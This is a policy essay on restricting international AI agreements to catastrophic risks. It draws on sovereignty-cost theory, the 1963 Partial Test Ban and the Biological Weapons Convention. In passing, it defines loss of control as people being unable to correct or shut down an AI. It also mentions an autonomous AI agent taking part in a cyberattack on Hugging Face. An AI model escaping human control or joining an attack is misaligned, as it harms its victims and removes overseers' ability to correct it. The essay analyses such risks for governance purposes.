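# Restricting International AI Agreements to Catastrophic Risks

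## The argument for a catastrophe-only agreement, and what a sovereignty cost is

Governments discuss artificial intelligence (AI) in many international bodies, on subjects ranging from biased hiring software and political deepfakes to the use of AI to design pathogens. A catastrophe-only agreement would cover few of these subjects. Its members would accept common rules on mass-casualty harm, such as AI-made biological weapons, and on loss of control, when people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. Each state would still decide for itself on discrimination, privacy, online speech and everything else.

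Supporters expect such an agreement to win governments that would refuse a broader one. Their expectation turns on sovereignty costs, meaning what a state gives up when an agreement limits its own choices or gives an outside body a say in them. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Some harms from AI cross borders, so no state can protect itself by regulating only at home.
2. States disagree about values, for instance about what a chatbot may say of religion or the ruling party, but not about mass death.
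3. Each subject added to an agreement adds a sovereignty cost.
4. Therefore an agreement with fewer subjects will have more members.

The clearest case of a harm that crosses borders comes from biology. A government can require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers, but a buyer turned away in one country can try companies in another. China has about 34% of the world's providers, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy that favours cooperation between Washington and Beijing on biological risk. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, similarly told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that AI systems escaping human control were a danger "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

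The premise about values is weaker than it looks, because two governments can both abhor mass death and still disagree about how likely AI is to cause it and who should pay to prevent it. The conclusion also does not follow from the premises. Adding a subject to the agreement brings benefits as well as costs, and it drives a state away only if the costs to that state outweigh everything the agreement offers it.

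### Who proposes to start narrow

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, presented the most prominent version of the proposal to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that this was the Council's first meeting to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Amodei wanted to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He then wanted systems that would let governments verify one another's commitments, followed by a global alert system for AI incidents.

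*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) gives the steps in that order. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists three areas of cooperation without a sequence, and adds common global standards for testing models. The difference matters to a hesitant government because a sequence lets it sign the ban, see how things go and decline verification later. If everything is proposed together, it has to weigh the whole package at once.

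Amodei warned the Council about two risks, misuse and models that outrun their developers' ability to control them. Eleven days earlier, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had listed serious economic disruption alongside them. In the essay, he hopes for more demanding commitments from companies in democratic countries than from authoritarian governments. The companies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", but Amodei identifies the difficulty of verifying compliance as a serious obstacle.

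His plan is better described as catastrophe-first than as catastrophe-only, since nothing in it rules out a later agreement on jobs or discrimination. But the later stages he describes only add checking and reporting on the same subjects.

Others have also proposed agreements on a single subject, but with very different demands. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI more capable than people. It would leave today's safe applications available, but a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training, halt dangerous research and track AI chips to catch violations.

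Some analysts would start with the two leading AI powers alone. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, expected no treaty from the US–China dialogue of September 2026, but advised both governments to begin with their shared concern about loss of control. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, recommended that the United States use the same dialogue to develop joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures.

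Even people who agree on starting with the gravest dangers disagree about which ones count. Bengio told the Council of three threats: catastrophic misuse, loss of control, and concentration of power. A government that already holds much power at home may well regard the third as a question of values.

### The objection about present harms

Critics reply that such an agreement neglects the harms AI does now. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, known for a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, made a similar objection in March 2023 to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They argued that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and passed over actual harms, including the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in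 a few hands. The objection also applies to a catastrophe-only agreement, which would leave all of these harms to national governments, including governments that ignore them or profit from them.

Clément Delangue, who heads the AI company Hugging Face, made a related complaint at the Security Council. Xinhua reported that he called the asymmetry of powerful AI between a few companies or countries and everyone else the biggest risk, and warned against letting fear-based narratives drive decisions. He did not dismiss the danger. An autonomous AI agent had taken part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face that July, and he saw the attack as a reason to favour open-source models and more disclosure.

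The AI companies asking for an agreement also have a stake in its terms. Experts who spoke to the Associated Press thought that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow. Roytburg adds that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet extensive testing and verification requirements. These concerns don't make the proposal wrong, but they are a reason to ask whether it leaves out the subjects on which rules would burden these companies most.

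Supporters of a narrow scope can fairly answer part of the objection, because an agreement that omits discrimination still leaves states free to legislate against it or join a second treaty about it. But supporters cannot promise that diplomats will have time and goodwill left for the second treaty. The critics also mostly dispute how valuable a narrow agreement would be. They could accept that it would attract more states and still think it the wrong agreement to spend years on.

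### Three levels of sovereignty cost

The prediction about membership rests on theory that predates the debate over AI. In 2000 the legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal tried to explain why states so often choose "soft" international law over "hard". They classified international arrangements by how precise their rules are, how binding the obligations are, and how far they delegate decisions to a third party. Hard law is high on all three. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) adopts this definition as a useful tool. Hard law makes promises more credible, but it also has higher sovereignty costs.

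Abbott and Snidal distinguish levels of severity:

- The cost is relatively low when a state merely accepts a rule that limits its behaviour in particular circumstances. It may get a worse result on some issue than it would have chosen, but it keeps its authority.
- The cost is greater when a state accepts outside authority over significant decisions. An international body then has a part in settling whole classes of questions, or the state has to change its laws and institutions. The right to withdraw softens the loss.
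- The cost is potentially greatest when an arrangement reaches into the relations between a state and its citizens or territory, the traditional core of sovereignty.

A ban on AI-made biological weapons seems to have a low sovereignty cost, because few governments want to keep that option and a ban alone gives no outsider authority over a government. Rules on what AI systems may tell citizens, or on how officials may use them to judge citizens, have a high sovereignty cost. So far, this comparison supports the case for a catastrophe-only agreement.

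The idea of sovereignty costs gives weaker support to a catastrophe-only agreement if the agreement needs foreign inspection to work. Abbott and Snidal also hold that sovereignty costs are especially high in national security, where rivals fear any unforeseen disadvantage, and that delegation is the main source of unforeseen sovereignty costs. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, matters to armies and intelligence services. A treaty that sent foreign inspectors into data centres would affect both territory and security, even if it covered only one subject. The number of subjects is therefore a poor measure of an agreement's sovereignty cost, because one subject can carry a higher cost than five others combined.

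Under the same theory, negotiators who want to keep many subjects can instead attract members by making the rules vaguer or non-binding, or by leaving out the third party. A broad, soft agreement might then attract as many states as a narrow, hard one, but it would change their behavior less.

Even if a treaty left out ethics and content, they might not remain domestic issues. Shaffer and Pollack argue that states unhappy with existing international law often promote new rules elsewhere to undermine it, especially when powerful states disagree about who gains and who loses. Their main example is the US-EU dispute over genetically modified food. States could likewise take disagreements over values in AI from one institution to another.

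### Internal and external affairs

In *National Sovereignty in an Interdependent World*, the economists Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger (2017) draw a formal line between the decisions an agreement may cover and those it should leave alone. They start from the norm that states do not intervene in one another's internal affairs. A decision is internal if the state's payoff from it does not depend on the actions of anyone abroad, and external otherwise. A voluntary agreement violates sovereignty if it commits a state on its internal affairs or distorts how its domestic institutions handle them, but not if it commits the state only on external affairs.

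Their basic model has two countries. The home government chooses a set of policies *i*, the foreign government chooses a set *i\**, and the countries affect each other only through a single variable *x*, such as the stock of fish in a shared sea or the global temperature. The home government's payoff, G(*i*, *x*), depends only on its own policies and *x*. The home country's contribution *g* and the foreign country's contribution *g\** (their fish catches or carbon emissions, for example) together determine the level of *x*.

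The home government then has two decisions to make. It first chooses its contribution *g*, which sets the level of *x* given what the other government does. This is an external affair, because the result depends on foreigners. It then chooses the best mix of policies to deliver that contribution. Once *g* and *x* are fixed, nothing foreigners do affects its payoff from the mix, so this second choice is internal.

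Negotiators who leave internal affairs alone and bargain only over *x* and the contributions can still reach any efficient outcome that they could have reached by bargaining over every policy. If they do write internal affairs into the agreement, a government that must hold one policy at an agreed setting will change its other policies from what it would otherwise have chosen. Bagwell and Staiger call this a "contamination effect". They show that, in general, an agreement with direct commitments on internal affairs violates a state's sovereignty over at least as many policy instruments as it preserves.

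The case for a catastrophe-only agreement is that catastrophic risks cross borders. An AI-designed pathogen could harm every state, and each state affects the yearly chance of a release by how well it guards its models and laboratories. By contrast, a rule on whether chatbots in one country may mock that country's president appears to affect nobody elsewhere. On this view, catastrophic risk is suited to a treaty, while ethics and content are domestic matters, and a clause on them would interfere with policies that the negotiators never discussed.

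The model itself gives reasons for caution, however. It distinguishes a state's contribution to a shared problem from how the state makes that contribution, rather than one subject from another. A treaty that limited how much risk each state may add would stay on the external side of this distinction. One that required licences for developers, or capped training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model), would prescribe the means. Fishing fleets can weigh their catch, but nobody can measure a country's contribution to the chance of a pandemic. Negotiators on AI will be tempted to write the means into the treaty because they can check the means but not the contribution.

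Whether ethics is an internal affair depends in part on what other governments care about. Bagwell and Staiger give the example of a government that cares about infant mortality in another country and can affect it through its exports of cribs. Infant mortality is then the variable that links the two countries. By the same reasoning, a government that cares about discrimination abroad, and whose companies sell the software that discriminates, has an external interest in that discrimination.

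The definition also has odd consequences in extreme cases. If one country's policies alone determine *x*, then *x* is that country's internal affair, no matter how much it harms the rest of the world. For example, if only one state had companies able to build systems that might escape control, any treaty limiting those companies would violate that state's sovereignty, even though the danger was global.

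A different difficulty arises when there are many countries, each too small to move *x* noticeably, because each country's contribution then counts as internal. If all governments want *x* to move in the same direction, their separate choices produce an inefficient result, and only an agreement that violates sovereignty can correct it. If they disagree about the direction, their separate choices are already efficient, so sovereignty and efficiency don't conflict. The case for a catastrophe-only agreement rests partly on governments sharing a view about mass death, and in this setting that shared view creates the conflict. The setting fits some AI risks better than others, because one careless laboratory in a small state could do enormous damage.

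### Scope, depth and delegation

Calling an agreement "narrow" is ambiguous, because agreements can vary separately in scope, depth and delegation. Scope is the range of subjects covered. Depth is how much the agreement makes its members change what they would otherwise do. Delegation is the authority it gives an outside body to interpret, inspect, judge or amend. A ban on AI-made biological weapons that provides for no inspectors is narrow in scope, probably shallow, and delegates no authority. The draft agreement on superintelligence is also narrow in scope, but very deep.

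The Toda Peace Institute, a research body on peace policy, answered Amodei with a proposal that combines limited scope with high delegation. It would give a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them. States may object to an agreement's depth or delegation without objecting to its scope. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that at the Security Council, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected both a pause and any "new global governance structure".

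The following example shows how the three dimensions affect membership. It has three states, P, Q and R, and two possible clauses, one on catastrophe and one on ethics and content. Each number in the table is an agreement's value to a state after subtracting sovereignty costs. A state joins if its total is above zero, and for now its payoff does not depend on who else joins.

| Agreement | P | Q | R | Members |
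|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe clause alone | +4 | +3 | +1 | P, Q, R |
| Ethics and content clause alone | +3 | −4 | −2 | P |
| Both clauses together | +7 | −1 | −1 | P |
| Catastrophe clause with an inspectorate | +2 | +1 | −1 | P, Q |

All three states would join an agreement with only the catastrophe clause. If the ethics clause were added, only P would join, because Q would gain 3 from the catastrophe clause but lose 4 from the ethics clause, and R would gain 1 but lose 2. This illustrates the argument for narrow scope, but the result depends on the sizes of the gains and losses, not the number of clauses. If Q lost only 2 from the ethics clause, it would still join the combined agreement, with a net gain of 1.

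If the agreement contains only the catastrophe clause but adds an inspectorate that costs each state 2, P and Q stay, but R's net benefit falls to −1 and it leaves. R leaves because of the added delegation, since the agreement's scope is unchanged. The second stage of Amodei's plan, which adds verification after the ban, faces this problem unless negotiators find a side benefit that brings R back. Greater depth can also drive a state out. If the catastrophe clause went from banning a weapon to capping training runs, and the cap cost Q 4, Q's net benefit would drop from +3 to −1, even though the agreement covered no new subject.

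The assumption that payoffs do not depend on membership keeps the arithmetic simple, but it conflicts with the premise that AI harms cross borders. Under that assumption, P should prefer the broad agreement, which is worth 7 to P even though P is its only member, to the narrow one, which is worth 4. Suppose instead that Q has the leading AI companies, so the catastrophe clause is worth nothing to P unless Q joins. The broad agreement, without Q, is then worth only 3 to P, while the narrow one, with Q, is still worth 4, so P has a reason to give up its ethics clause.

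Interdependence can also reduce membership. If P and Q restrain themselves, R gets much of the resulting safety without signing, so it has less reason to join. How much that matters depends on what R could do. If R has no advanced AI and no laboratories that could misuse it, a two-member agreement with inspectors may protect everyone better than a three-member agreement without them. But if a terrorist group would rent its computers in R, R's membership may matter most.

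## The 1963 Partial Test Ban: a treaty narrowed to avoid inspectors

In the example of the three states, R accepts a ban on catastrophic uses of AI but leaves once it comes with inspectors. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had a similar problem when they tried to ban nuclear weapon tests between 1958 and 1963. They reached agreement by dropping the part of the ban that seemed to need inspectors. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but permits them underground.

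Fallout had made testing a public issue. In March 1954 an American device at Bikini atoll exploded with a force of about 15 megatons, almost double what was predicted, and the fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, according to the U.S. Department of State's history of the treaty, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the three powers from 1953 to 1958.

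The negotiators first narrowed the talks to testing alone. In May 1955 the Soviet Union proposed a test ban as one part of a plan to cut conventional forces and eliminate nuclear weapons. The Western powers then spent three years making a ban conditional on other measures, such as an end to the production of nuclear material for weapons. The United States and Britain dropped that condition in January 1959, but agreement took another four and a half years because the two sides still could not settle how to check compliance.

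### The dispute over inspections

An explosion in the air produces detectable radioactive debris, sound waves and electromagnetic signals. An underground explosion may produce only a tremor, which can look like an earthquake. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and designed a network of about 170 control posts. Burr and Montford report that the network was expected to detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors to find out what had caused them.

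American underground tests later that year seemed to show that the experts had been too optimistic, and the United States told the Soviet delegation so in January 1959. The Soviet side objected to the new figures, with good reason. US Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, which was part of the reason the United States demanded many inspections. Their work was so secret that the error went unnoticed for several years.

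The two sides haggled over the number of visits per year. The figures below come from Burr and Montford and from Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), except the offer of 30, which comes from a press report in Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Before late 1961 | 12 to 20 a year | 3 a year |
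| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 a year | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 a year | 2 or 3 a year |
| Spring 1963 | 7 a year, then reportedly 30 over seven years | 2 or 3 a year |
| 15 July 1963 | Inspections still required for a full ban | None |

The two sides came close on the number of inspections. Thirty visits over seven years is slightly more than four a year, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. But they still disagreed about how large an area a team could search, who could serve on it, and what kind of tremor would justify a visit. A misunderstanding made agreement harder. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four inspections, while Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. The conversation had been informal and without an interpreter, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

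Khrushchev objected to having any inspectors in the Soviet Union. The U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* records the American ambassador's report in July 1962 that Khrushchev was "obsessed with idea we want to locate his missiles". He later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. His suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed society. Kennedy promised to keep the visits free of espionage, but inspectors would still have seen whatever was on the way to a test site. Even three visits a year would thus have intruded heavily on Soviet sovereignty, because they could have exposed military secrets.

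Washington also refused a Soviet proposal to agree on the ban first and add the controls later, because it feared endorsing a ban without controls and then waiting indefinitely for them. Amodei's plan for AI follows the same order as the Soviet proposal.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, each with its own reservations, and the pause held for almost three years without inspections. France, which had not promised to stop, exploded its first nuclear device in February 1960. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later.

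### What the treaty bans and how states check it

Eisenhower proposed a narrower treaty, banning only atmospheric tests, in April 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered versions of it in 1961 and 1962. Moscow rejected all of these offers, but on 2 July 1963 Khrushchev called for a ban in the three environments that both sides could already monitor. By then the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and Moscow's quarrel with China had grown worse. The narrow scope made agreement possible, but the Soviet Union wanted it only after these political changes.

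Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. Khrushchev said at once that he would not accept a single inspection, according to American envoy Harriman's report of the meeting, *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. He compared the inspectors to a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. He still favoured a full ban without inspections, but he would sign a three-environment ban immediately because it needed none. Harriman agreed to the narrower ban as a first step.

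The negotiators finished in ten days, partly because they kept other subjects out. The Soviet Union stopped insisting on a non-aggression pact as a condition, and Harriman stopped pressing for limits on the spread of nuclear weapons when the Soviets showed no interest. The three foreign ministers signed the treaty on 5 August, the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it entered into force on 10 October.

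The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. An underground explosion breaks the treaty only if it spreads radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state that set it off. This clause comes close to Bagwell and Staiger's line between internal and external affairs, since it limits only what crosses the border.

The treaty creates no inspectorate or other organisation, so each state monitors the others with its own instruments. Kennedy (1963), in *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, described it as prohibiting "only those nuclear tests that we ourselves can police." He added that no government could be sure of hiding a forbidden test, and that it would have little reason to try because it could still test legally underground.

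In one respect, the lack of inspectors made the ban broader. The Anglo-American draft allowed peaceful explosions if the parties consented, but the final text forbids them in the three environments. Acting Secretary of State George Ball explained that, without additional controls, observers could not easily tell a peaceful explosion from a weapon test. The United States gave up the exception in return for a right to withdraw from the treaty.

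### Cleaner air and more tests

The three original parties stopped atmospheric testing completely but continued other nuclear tests. The table shows totals of the annual counts in Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*, where "atmospheric" includes a few underwater tests.

| Tests | 1945–1963 | 1964–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| US, USSR and Britain, atmospheric | 457 | 0 |
| US, USSR and Britain, underground | 136 | 1,199 |
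| France and China, atmospheric | 4 | 69 |
| France and China, underground | 5 | 177 |
| India, Pakistan and North Korea, underground | 0 | 11 |
| All tests | 602 | 1,456 |

About 71% of all nuclear tests took place after 1963. The annual world total peaked at 178 in 1962 and stayed between 44 and 79 from 1964 to 1984. The treaty explains only part of the move underground, since the United States had already held 57 underground tests in 1962, more than in any later year. The Soviet Union changed far more, going from two underground tests before 1964 to 494 afterwards.

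Fallout fell sharply after the treaty. *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, a review by the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, estimates that the average person's yearly dose from atmospheric tests peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and was below 0.006 in the 1990s. The treaty accounts for only part of this drop, because France and China kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, and much of the older debris decayed in the meantime. But it ended atmospheric testing by the United States and the Soviet Union, which had held 117 such tests in 1962 alone. Ending those tests was a substantial gain. Burr and Montford cite a tentative American finding that fallout from the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

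### Why France and China stayed out

In the following years, 108 states signed the treaty, but most had no nuclear weapons to test. France and China, whose refusal mattered most, never signed.

France considered a ban on testing alone too narrow. It had said since the 1950s that it would keep testing until the nuclear powers agreed to stop producing weapons, convert their stocks and ban possession and use. China regarded the treaty as superpower hypocrisy and saw the Soviet Union's part in it as directed against China. The second view had some basis, since Kennedy's advisers hoped a test ban would isolate China and hinder its weapons programme. China exploded its first device in October 1964.

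The same rule affected states unequally. Kennedy assured the Senate that the United States had more experience of underground testing than any other nation. A state just starting a weapons programme had none, and underground tests were more expensive. A catastrophe-only agreement on AI could meet the same resistance if it banned methods that leading states had finished using but allowed the ones they had mastered.

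### Did the partial ban delay a full one?

Critics say the treaty removed the fallout that had frightened the public, and with it the pressure on governments to stop testing altogether. Some officials who wanted to keep testing had favoured a partial ban for years. In January 1959 John McCone, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, urged a ban on atmospheric tests that would allow underground testing until the parties agreed on verification. Macmillan worried that any permitted testing would give new nuclear powers a loophole.

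To get the treaty ratified, Kennedy also had to commit the government to underground testing, which the treaty did not ban. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the White House continued these tests and improved detection. Kennedy told reporters in August 1963 that the country had held 97 underground tests in two years and would continue with "a vigorous series". Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop their weapons by making underground tests routine.

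Defenders reply that the treaty helped make later agreements possible. Its preamble commits the three original parties to seek an end to all test explosions, and Kennedy told the Senate that it could open a way to further agreements. The Outer Space Treaty followed in 1967 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. But American officials were already working towards both aims in 1962, which weakens the case that the test ban led to these treaties. A later US–Soviet treaty that banned underground tests above 150 kilotons fits the defenders' case better. Each side could check compliance with seismic instruments, as *Nuclear Test Ban Treaties* explains, so better detection allowed a somewhat wider ban.

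The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans tests in all environments, opened for signature in 1996, 33 years after the partial ban. It is still not in force because nine states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* (2025). Six states had also proposed extending the 1963 treaty to all environments, but this failed in January 1991 because any amendment needs the votes of all three original parties, and the United States made clear that it would block one.

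*The Purposes of Arms Control* helps explain why the two camps talk past each other. People who want disarmament often accept limited measures as steps in a long programme, while people who want a stable military balance tend to see such measures as missed chances to control the whole problem.

In July 1963 Khrushchev would sign a full ban only without inspections and Kennedy only with them, so the partial ban did not displace a full one. The critics have a better case about the decades that followed. Science for Peace reports that during Reagan's presidency the geophysicists Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden argued that a full ban no longer required on-site inspections. Governments that had grown used to underground testing still defended the exception for it after the technical reason had weakened.

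### What the same test would leave out for AI

The 1963 negotiators decided which tests to ban based on what they could verify from outside, rather than on which activity was most dangerous. Atmospheric tests did more harm to bystanders, but underground tests could also improve weapons capable of killing millions of people in a war.

A released AI model is the easiest thing to check from abroad. A foreign government can buy access to it, or download it if the developer has published its weights, and test whether it helps to design a pathogen. Training and internal use are much harder to observe. Satellites can photograph a data centre and trade records may show where chips went, but neither reveals what the chips are computing or what a company's unreleased model is doing.

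A treaty limited to what outsiders can check would therefore cover released models and leave frontier training and internal use to each state. That would help against non-state misuse, since most criminals and terrorists would depend on released models. It would do little about loss of control, which could begin inside a company before a model is released. It might also encourage developers to keep their most dangerous systems in-house, as the Soviet Union moved its tests underground.

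The ban on peaceful explosions illustrates a further difficulty for an AI treaty. The treaty might forbid only training meant to produce dangerous capabilities, but from outside, that training could look the same as training for medical research. Without inspectors, negotiators would probably have to limit all training above a certain size, including harmless work. The agreement would still aim only to prevent catastrophe, but it would affect much more of each state's economy.

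## The Biological Weapons Convention: a narrow ban without verification

The three original parties to the 1963 test ban left out the explosions they could not check from abroad. Nine years later, the same governments agreed to ban all biological weapons, although they had no reliable way to check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological weapons, and to destroy any they already have. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans their use.

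The Biological Weapons Convention is among the closest existing treaties to a catastrophe-only agreement. It covers one kind of weapon, and almost every state belongs to it. It already applies to the weapons in Amodei's proposed ban, because it forbids biological weapons regardless of how they are designed. A new ban would have to add something the convention lacks, such as rules for AI developers or a way to catch violators.

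Negotiators reached agreement by limiting the treaty to biological weapons. Until the late 1960s, governments had discussed biological and chemical weapons together. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, since armies relied on them less, and the Soviet Union dropped its objection in 1971. A separate chemical weapons treaty, which provided for inspectors, followed in 1993.

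President Nixon renounced germ weapons in November 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for weapons that are slow, unpredictable and unnecessary to a nuclear power. His decision did not depend on what other governments did, so the United States had less reason to insist on inspections in the convention than it had with nuclear tests. Governments might also give up AI-made pathogens whatever their rivals do, but they are much less likely to limit their training of frontier AI without knowing whether their rivals have done so too.

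### A ban on purposes

The convention bans any biological agent or toxin "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, without listing specific agents. Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion. *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), one of Richard Guthrie's reports from the treaty's meetings, describes it as the concept underpinning the whole convention.

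For example, a laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but growing them by the tonne would break the convention if no vaccine programme could use that much. The rule has no threshold of harm, so it bans germs meant for a single assassination as well as those meant for an attack on a city. It also protects crops and livestock. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must cover that full range.

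In law, this rule works well for dual-use technologies, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Vaccine makers and brewers can keep using equipment that would be illegal in a weapons programme. The rule also covers new discoveries. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) reports that in August 2026 American researchers used AI to design new viruses. Those viruses attack only bacteria, but if someone designed one as a weapon against people, the ban would apply without amendment, whereas a list of banned agents drawn up in 1972 would not have included it.

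Compliance is hard to verify because an inspector can see a fermenter but not what its owner intends to do with it. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that the same equipment and processes can make a medicine or a weapon, and that some experts increasingly believe true verification may be impossible. Nuclear inspectors can compare the amount of material entering a plant with the amount leaving it. *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025) explains that such comparisons are unreliable for germs because they multiply and die. A violator could also destroy a stock before an inspection and regrow it afterwards from a single vial.

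Inspection can still detect some violations. The Chemical Weapons Convention also bases its ban on purpose, but it adds lists of chemicals that members must declare and inspectors can look for. Unusually large quantities of supplies can also reveal a biological weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of bacterial growth medium, far more than its hospitals could use. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. But the Security Council had imposed these inspections on a defeated country and given the inspectors sweeping rights of access that few governments would grant voluntarily.

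### 189 members and no inspectors

Comoros and Kiribati joined the convention in 2025, bringing the membership to 189. Only eight states, including Israel and Egypt, are not members. In November 2026 the convention still had no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). A small support unit in Geneva serves the members, and the whole convention appears to run on about $2 million a year, based on figures from CBW Events.

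Members have agreed to report every year on matters such as their laboratories and vaccine plants. By early December 2025, a record 117 members had reported that year, but this was only 62% of the membership. The reports can build trust, but governments did not design them to test compliance.

A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, whose five permanent members have vetoes. Russia was the first to use the complaint procedure, in 2022, over American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation. Fluegel calls the Russian campaign disinformation. The lack of inspectors hurt the accused, because the convention had no trusted body that could examine the charge and dismiss it.

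### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and broke it from the start. During the 1970s it greatly enlarged its weapons programme and hid much of it in a network of seemingly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. The network and the military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a weapons plant, but the convention gave them no right to visit. The truth came out in other ways. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues then investigated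 in the city and found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

The convention may have given the Soviet Union an advantage, since the United States, its main rival, had closed its biological weapons programme. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected that belief, so their absence harmed the United States, which was complying, as well as protecting the Soviet Union. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit one another's facilities, but the visits stopped within a few years, before Western teams had entered Russia's military biological laboratories.

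### Why the verification protocol failed in 2001

In 1993 a group of government experts identified 21 possible verification measures and reported that some would strengthen the convention. Members then negotiated a protocol, or additional treaty, for more than six years. Under the 2001 draft, states would have declared their most relevant facilities, and a new inspectorate would have visited some of these and investigated alleged violations.

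On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that no changes could make it acceptable. He argued that it would neither catch nor deter violators, because so many ordinary laboratories and factories could make germ weapons. He also argued that it would endanger the secrets of American biodefence and private companies. American officials also feared that it would weaken export controls. The talks required consensus, so the refusal stopped them, although CBW Events reports that some delegations wanted to continue.

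Mahley's two main arguments, that the inspections were too weak and that they were too intrusive, can both be true. Visits might miss a hidden programme unless they were thorough enough to expose trade secrets. The two sides disagreed mainly about the value of a modest chance of detection. Supporters of the protocol thought that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive.

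About six weeks later, *The New York Times* revealed that the Pentagon had built a small germ plant from commercially available equipment to learn whether terrorists could do the same. The government considered the project defensive and therefore legal. An inspector would have found a working germ plant, with little evidence of its purpose beyond the government's word.

The treaty's subject did not change between 1972 and 2001. The United States accepted the ban but refused the inspectorate, as R does in the example of the three states. The protocol would have reduced states' sovereignty by delegating authority and by reaching into military and commercial laboratories.

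### Trump's AI verification system

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. *Trump Pushes UN-Backed AI System to Enforce Bioweapons Ban*, an article in The New American, a magazine hostile to globalism, said the proposal seemed to contradict Trump's rhetoric. Russia called the idea "brilliant". NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed the attention from a head of state.

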